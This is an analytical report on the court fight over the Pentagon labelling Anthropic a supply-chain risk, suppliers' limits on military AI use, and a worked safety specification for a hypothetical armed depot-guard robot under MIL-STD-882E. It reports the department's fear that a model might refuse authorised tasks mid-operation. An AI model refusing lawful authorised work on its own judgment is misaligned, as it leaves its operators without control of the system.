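Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

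### Should a supplier hold the limit?

The department's best argument is that a commander must know what software will do before relying on it in combat. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" the company might change Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. If a model refused a task during a missile attack, the supplier would in effect have vetoed it without seeing the radar. The supplier is also outside the chain of command, and voters can't remove it. A force that bought from five companies might have to work with five sets of restrictions.

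Anthropic's best argument is Amodei's claim that today's most capable models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, since the developer is well placed to know how its model fails. He accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and says the exceptions his company sought "relate to high-level usage areas", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. The company also disclosed its terms, so the department could plan around them or choose another supplier. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, similarly distinguished a supply-chain threat from "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

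The Pentagon could address the fear of a sudden change in the model by running a fixed version, testing its refusals before deployment and approving each update. The two sides would still disagree about who may decide that a lawful use is too dangerous. The reliability argument depends on how good the models are, so a contract based on it should specify which test results would lift the restriction.

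A supplier's limit is also easy to avoid, because the Pentagon could remove Claude and buy from companies with looser terms. A law would bind the department whichever model it bought.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. According to the company's published account, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Axios had reported days earlier that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified networks.

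OpenAI's restriction sounds similar to Anthropic's but depends on government rules. An autonomous weapon that passed the directive's review could therefore satisfy OpenAI's term but violate a flat ban on lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI has said its contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed. That would preserve the limit if the Pentagon later weakened the directive, but would not make the limit stricter than the 2023 text.

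Suppliers also differ in what they can check. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. These arrangements could let it see some of the requests sent to its models, while a company that hands over a model for use on a closed military network may never see any.

Even a complete record of requests might not reveal a violation, because a request such as "Rank these six vehicles by threat" looks the same whether an analyst reads the answer or a program sends it straight to a missile. The supplier would need to inspect the connection between the model and the weapon and confirm that a person must give approval there. An engineer from the supplier with a security clearance could do this, or DOT&E could do it and report the result to both sides. Either would need to repeat the inspection whenever the Pentagon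 changed the connection.

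## Safety standards and a worked specification for an armed ground robot

An inspector who has to confirm that a person approves each attack needs something more exact than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Safety engineers therefore start from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident, and write a requirement against each one that a weapon can pass or fail. For a remote-controlled robot with a gun, the steps might look like this:

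1. Policy: operators must be able to exercise judgement over the use of force.
2. Hazard: the gun fires although no operator has decided to shoot.
3. Requirement: the firing circuit stays open unless two different valid messages, each sent by a separate action at the operator's station, arrive in the right order within five seconds.
4. Test: testers send one message alone, both in the wrong order, a late pair and a recording of an old pair, 1,000 times each. The circuit must stay open every time.

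A robot that passes this test fires only after someone has acted twice, but that person may not have looked at the target. A second requirement could disable the trigger unless the operator's video is less than half a second old, although no requirement can ensure that the operator thinks before firing.

### How MIL-STD-882E sets the amount of checking

The Pentagon's standard method for this work is in *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A safety team first rates the worst accident a hazard could cause.

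| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

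For hardware, the team combines severity with probability, on a scale that runs from "frequent" to "improbable", or less than about one in a million. That doesn't work well for software. Engineers can measure how fast brake pads wear out, but a program has no comparable history and will repeat the same mistake whenever it meets the same input. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has, in five categories:

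- Autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and step in before an accident.
- Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene.
- Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that a separate controller must complete, and independent backups cover each dangerous condition.
- Influential: the software only gives the operator information, and avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator's response.
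- No safety impact.

These names don't match the ones in Directive 3000.09. A missile that flies only to a target its operator selected is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, but the software that moves its fins could fall into the autonomous category here.

Severity and control category together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of checking.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
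|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 doesn't require the code analysis, and index 3 doesn't require the design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. If a team skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. The matrix therefore allows a team to field poorly checked software, but only if an official formally accepts the risk.

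### What a human action or an interlock changes

Suppose a robot's software finds a person and fires, and nobody can intervene. The standard classes the software as autonomous and the severity as catastrophic, as it does for any hazard that can kill, and the resulting index is 1. Giving the operator a veto, meaning a stop button and enough time to use it, moves the software into the semi-autonomous category but leaves the index at 1. If the operator must instead consent by completing each firing command, and independent backups exist, the index becomes 2, which is slightly less strict.

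The operator's action gets that credit only if it is independent of the software. If one computer draws the box around the target, reads the trigger and closes the firing circuit, a single fault could cause all three. An interlock, which blocks an action until some condition holds, prevents this. One example is a relay in the gun's power supply that only a separate receiver can close. While the relay is open, the gun has no power, even if the main software crashes or sends a fire command by mistake.

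The interlock needs checking too. The Department of Defense counts firmware and complex programmable logic as software, so a receiver that decodes messages and closes the relay would probably be at index 1 itself. But the full analysis now covers perhaps a few hundred lines of code, rather than the millions it might otherwise have covered. Run-time monitors can reduce the amount of code that needs full analysis in the same way.

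A better category doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. The separate controller that completes a command is a "control entity", which the Pentagon's current guide for uncrewed systems defines as a human or software. A designer could therefore move from index 1 to index 2 by having one program approve another's shots. If a customer wants a human in that role, the contract needs to specify one.

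### Rules for arming, firing, lost links and handovers

MIL-STD-882E applies to every kind of defence system. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) gave more specific advice for uncrewed machines. The department replaced it with the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021).

Both guides advise crews to load and power weapons as late as possible. This shortens the time in which a fault could fire the gun.

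The 2007 guide is more exact about firing. It calls for at least two independent messages in the proper sequence, each from a separate action and at least one from outside the vehicle. The 2021 guide prefers human control, but it allows a weapon to fire with the consent of either a human or a controlling program, under criteria that an operator has set or checked beforehand in the program's case. It therefore accepts preset limits as well as consent for each shot, and it suggests that launching the vehicle can count as authorisation to fire. Elsewhere, it advises that AI should not control the "engage/fire" functions and that an authorised human should define the targets in advance. These passages are consistent if the controlling program is a simple one with fixed rules.

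A vehicle that loses its control link should enter a state its designers chose beforehand. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that loses its link, keeps rolling down a slope and hits someone. It also wants an abort function outside the AI software, perhaps with its own command path, so that one failure can't disable both the robot's normal controls and the means of stopping it.

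In a handover, the outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming one confirms that they have all the data they need. The outgoing operator sends the message to take over only after this confirmation. Both operators need training in the procedure.

All of this is advice, and a programme can depart from it by documenting its reasons and having the responsible official accept the risk. When the Department of Defense's working groups compared their rules with more than 115 existing documents in 2007, they found that no department-wide or service policy covered late arming, the abort function or the two-message rule. They wrote "shall" into many of the rules to show how concerned they were, but the 2021 rules all use "should".

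### What happened with armed ground robots

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. A soldier drove the robot and fired its gun by remote control, and it had no software for choosing targets.

In 2008, an Army official told a conference that the gun on a SWORDS robot had moved when nobody intended it to. Websites turned this into a story that the robots had aimed at their own soldiers and been sent home. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, replied that there had been three unintended movements, all during tests before the Army certified the robot as safe. It blamed a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that overheated on a slope. There is no good evidence that a SWORDS robot ever fired at its crew. The robot had no targeting software, so it could not have selected them as targets.

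A loaded gun that swings round because of a loose wire is dangerous to the people beside it. Removing the crew can also remove protection that nobody had thought of as part of the design. In an example from the Department of Defense's 2007 guide, the gunner on a crewed vehicle can easily check the gun mount's mechanical safety catch, but an uncrewed vehicle has nobody there to check it. The same guide warns that the military was rushing many uncrewed prototypes to war zones without an effective safety programme.

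Later Army vehicles are much larger. A photograph published by Breaking Defense shows a Project Origin vehicle, a stand-in for the planned Robotic Combat Vehicle, in a live-fire exercise in 2021. Such an exercise can show that the gun works on a range, where everyone knows the positions of the targets and the other troops. Three robots in Iraq and some range firing provide little evidence for estimating how often such machines fail.

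Directive 3000.09's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may also make the rules for future ground robots looser than they look. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies and an autonomous cannon could wander near enemy tanks and fight them without senior approval as long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have people inside.

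### A robot that guards a depot

The robot in this specification and its figures are hypothetical. It weighs two tonnes, runs on tracks and carries a machine gun that fires 10 rounds a second. It patrols the fence of an ammunition depot at night. An operator in a bunker supervises it, and a guard commander beside the operator holds the key that arms the gun. Cameras on fixed masts give both of them a view that doesn't depend on the robot.

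The operator selects each target, so the robot counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. The exemption for defending vehicles would not cover an autonomous mode, because the gun targets people.

The robot can detect a person 300 metres from the fence, and the crew must decide before that person is within 50 metres of it. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers those 250 metres in 50 seconds. Detection and aiming take 10 seconds, which leaves 40 for human decisions. That is enough time for consent, so the runner's speed does not justify letting the software fire by itself. A truck at 20 metres per second would leave only 2.5 seconds, so the site should use a concrete barrier to stop trucks.

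| Function | Who decides | What they see | Time allowed | When consent expires | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | The operator approves a route, and software drives it | Map, live video, brake and link status | No limit before departure | After one round or 30 minutes | The robot finishes the round, parks and locks its brakes |
| Detecting | The commander approves a sector, and software raises alerts | Map of the sector, patrol times, known civilian paths | Before the shift | At the end of the shift | No alerts without an approved sector; an alert that nobody answers in 5 s sounds in the guardroom |
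| Selecting | The operator marks one person | The robot's video and thermal image, a mast camera, and the age of each picture | 20 s | After 30 s, or when the tracker loses the person for 1 s | No target; guards go to check |
| Arming | The commander turns and holds a key | The mast camera and the positions of friendly patrols, without the software's label | 10 s | After 20 s, on release of the key, or at any change of target or operator | The gun has no power |
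| Firing | The operator presses "enable", then holds the trigger | Live video less than 0.5 s old, gun direction and "armed" light | 10 s | On release of the trigger, or after 5 rounds | The gun doesn't fire |
| Ceasing fire | The operator, the commander or any sentry with a stop button | A light and a tone whenever the gun is armed | The gun must stop within 0.3 s of the command | Never; firing again needs new consent | The gun stops if it receives no valid signal for 0.3 s |

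The commander's display leaves out the software's label on purpose, so that the second approval doesn't rest on the same evidence as the first.

| Function | What the log keeps | How testers check it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Route, speed, operator's name and every stop | Cut the link on the steepest slope; the robot must halt within 2 m | 1 |
| Detecting | Raw images, software version, alerts and response times | Volunteers walk, run and crawl past at night and in rain; testers count misses and false alerts | 2 |
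| Selecting | All camera views, time spent, selections and refusals | Stage alerts with farm workers and friendly patrols, with the gun disconnected; count wrong selections | 2 |
| Arming | Each turn of the key and the state of the gun's power | Turn the key while the robot is moving, or with no target; the gun must stay without power | 1 |
| Firing | Both messages with their times, and the rounds fired | Send single, swapped, late and replayed messages; the circuit must stay open | 1 for the interlock, 2 for the main software |
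| Ceasing fire | Who gave the command, and the rounds fired after it | Send stop commands at random moments during live fire into a bank, with jamming in some runs | 1 |

Each function could contribute to a death, so the severity is catastrophic in every row. Moving is at index 1 because the operator has only a veto over the driving. Detection is at index 2 because the mast cameras give the crew an independent check. If the masts were cut to save money, a reviewer would probably move detection to index 1.

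The robot can fire only while parked at one of four prepared posts with its brakes locked. This keeps two dangerous states, driving and being armed, from occurring together. At each post, a steel dock holds the hull in line, so a simple metal stop on the turret can keep the gun facing outwards. The stop would be useless on a moving robot, because the whole hull could turn towards the barracks.

To hand over the robot, the outgoing operator parks it and the commander removes the key. The incoming operator then confirms the video, map and stop command before accepting control. Testers should cut the link at every step and check that the robot never has two operators or none. If it has none, it should stay parked with the gun off.

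When an armed robot loses its link, someone will eventually have to walk up to it. Both Pentagon guides advise treating the robot as unsafe until someone has verified its state, because a gun without power may still have a round in the chamber. The robot therefore needs a large isolation switch at the back, outside the gun's arc of fire.

Testing alone can't show that an accidental shot is improbable. If the programme wants the chance of one to be below one in a million per alert, testers would need about three million simulated alerts without a failure to support that with 95% confidence. At one alert every ten seconds, this would take almost a year. Showing that each of two separate barriers fails less than once in a thousand alerts would take only about 3,000 failure-free tests per barrier. Multiplying their failure rates gives roughly one in a million, but only if the barriers fail independently.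 A shared battery or a loose wire that affects both would invalidate the calculation, so analysts have to look for common causes of failure as well as count successful tests.

### Eight rounds after the stop command

The delay in a stop command translates directly into bullets:

Extra rounds = rate of fire × delay

If the gun fires 10 rounds a second and the stop command takes 0.8 seconds to take effect, the gun fires 10 × 0.8 = 8 more rounds. If the operator also needs 0.7 seconds to notice the mistake and press the button, that adds 7 rounds, for a total of 15.

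The 0.3-second limit in the specification reduces the eight shots to three. Testers should measure the delay from the button press to the last shot, because a log that records only when the command arrived would leave out the gun's own delay.

The five-round limit protects people better than the stop command does. A five-round burst lasts less than half a second, so a stop command with a 0.8-second delay would arrive after the burst had ended and could only prevent the next one. The limit also works when the operator doesn't notice a problem.

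Because the gun stops when its signal disappears, lost messages can stop it when it is needed. If the station sends a message every 0.1 seconds and 5% of them are lost at random, three in a row will be lost, stopping the gun, about once every 14 minutes of continuous fire. Real interference comes in clusters, so it would interrupt the gun more often, and an attacker could disarm the robot by jamming the signal. The depot therefore still needs human guards who can respond without the robot.

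### Approval at the end or limits from the start

Developments Today describes a proposal called "Synthesized Command & Control", whose proponents argue that approval just before a strike comes too late. By then, software may already have chosen where to position forces, which targets to rank first and which options to show. The proponents want programmers to build the commander's intentions into the software as constraints, so that it never generates options outside them.

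MIL-STD-882E partly supports this. It ranks safety measures from most to least effective: designs that eliminate the hazard, design changes that reduce the risk, engineered devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. For hazards that can kill, the Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. A metal stop that prevents the gun from pointing at the barracks therefore ranks far above an order not to aim there. Limits also work equally well when the operator is tired, and they reduce the number of proposals the operator reviews, which leaves fewer chances to approve a wrong one.

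But limits only cover situations that someone foresaw. The designers can fix the gun's arc, its range and the length of a burst, but they would struggle to write a rule that recognises a surrendering man, a drunk soldier who has lost his pass or a child looking for a dog. A guard commander understands what "protect the depot" means, but a program needs much more specific instructions. Commanders may also disagree about what they intend, or change their minds as the situation changes.

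The guard robot needs both the limits and the approval step. The limits prevent the worst outcomes regardless of what anyone decides, and the approval step covers people who walk into the area where the robot can still fire. If there isn't enough money or time to build both at once, the limits should come first, because engineers can test them and they still work when the operator makes a mistake. That order would be wrong for a robot that patrols a town, where almost any useful firing arc would contain civilians and the limits would exclude very little.

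### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the armed services may no longer repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Commanders should consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system. The memo does not change the existing rules on operational use.

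It also sets a default for when the officials themselves don't respond. If an approving office doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's front office. This is safer than treating silence as approval.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a version of the guidance dated 5 November. It mainly changes which lawyers receive the completed reviews. Officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

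The case for speed is good. Unauthorised drones have appeared over US bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and a base waiting for paperwork is less protected against them. A second review of an unchanged system will often find nothing new. Suppose a base expects one damaging attack every 200 days and a new system would stop half of them. A repeat review that takes 60 days then allows 60 ÷ 200 × 0.5 = 0.15 additional attacks on average. If the review has a 2% chance of preventing an accident, it is worth the wait only if that accident would do at least 7.5 times as much damage as an attack.

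The calculation changes if the system has changed. If the same review then had a 30% chance of preventing an accident, it would be worthwhile even if the accident did only half as much damage as an attack. A great deal therefore depends on who decides what counts as a "material change", and they can easily get it wrong. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after 40 seconds. Its engineers had reused software from the Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need in flight. On the new rocket, the unchanged code tried to store a number in a space too small for it, and the resulting error sent the engine nozzles to their limits.

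Interim approvals carry a similar risk, because troops may come to depend on a system before anyone finishes checking it. An expiry date and a list of the remaining tests would help. For anything that fires bullets, a new software version, type of target or location should count as a material change until someone shows otherwise. If the depot's robot received approval to shoot at drones, that approval should not extend to people. Moving the robot to a base beside a town would create a new hazard even if it shot only at drones, because bullets that miss could land in the town.

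### What these standards cannot verify in learned software

The robot's person detector would almost certainly be a neural network, and the checks in MIL-STD-882E are poorly suited to it. An analyst can compare ordinary software with its specification, but the Department of Defense's 2021 guide acknowledges that a function learned from examples may not have one. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour depends on millions of learned values. A team could therefore complete every task for index 1 without knowing how the detector will behave in snow.

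Testing fills only part of the gap. A detector that correctly ignores 3,000 images of deer has been shown to work only on similar deer in similar light. The guide acknowledges that no finite amount of testing is certain to reveal every outcome. One of its charts grades how far engineers can verify different kinds of software, from "verifiable" for simple automatic functions to "partially verifiable" for more complex AI, with "TBD" for the most autonomous functions. The guide treats an accepted method for verifying AI as outside its scope, and warns that gaps in the required analysis could prevent engineers from certifying a system.

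Software that keeps learning in service is harder still, because each change can invalidate earlier tests and two robots of the same model may behave differently. The guide recommends letting an operator switch learning off and preventing new behaviour from affecting safety functions until someone has validated it. The depot's robot should leave the factory with learning disabled, and its owners should treat each retrained detector as a new component.

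In the meantime, the guide recommends "deterministic checkpoints", where an operator or a simple, fully verified program reviews what the complex software plans to do. Such a program can confirm that the gun is inside its arc, that the video is fresh and that the burst will end after five rounds. Because it cannot confirm that the figure at the fence is an attacker, the specification also tests the crew with staged alerts.
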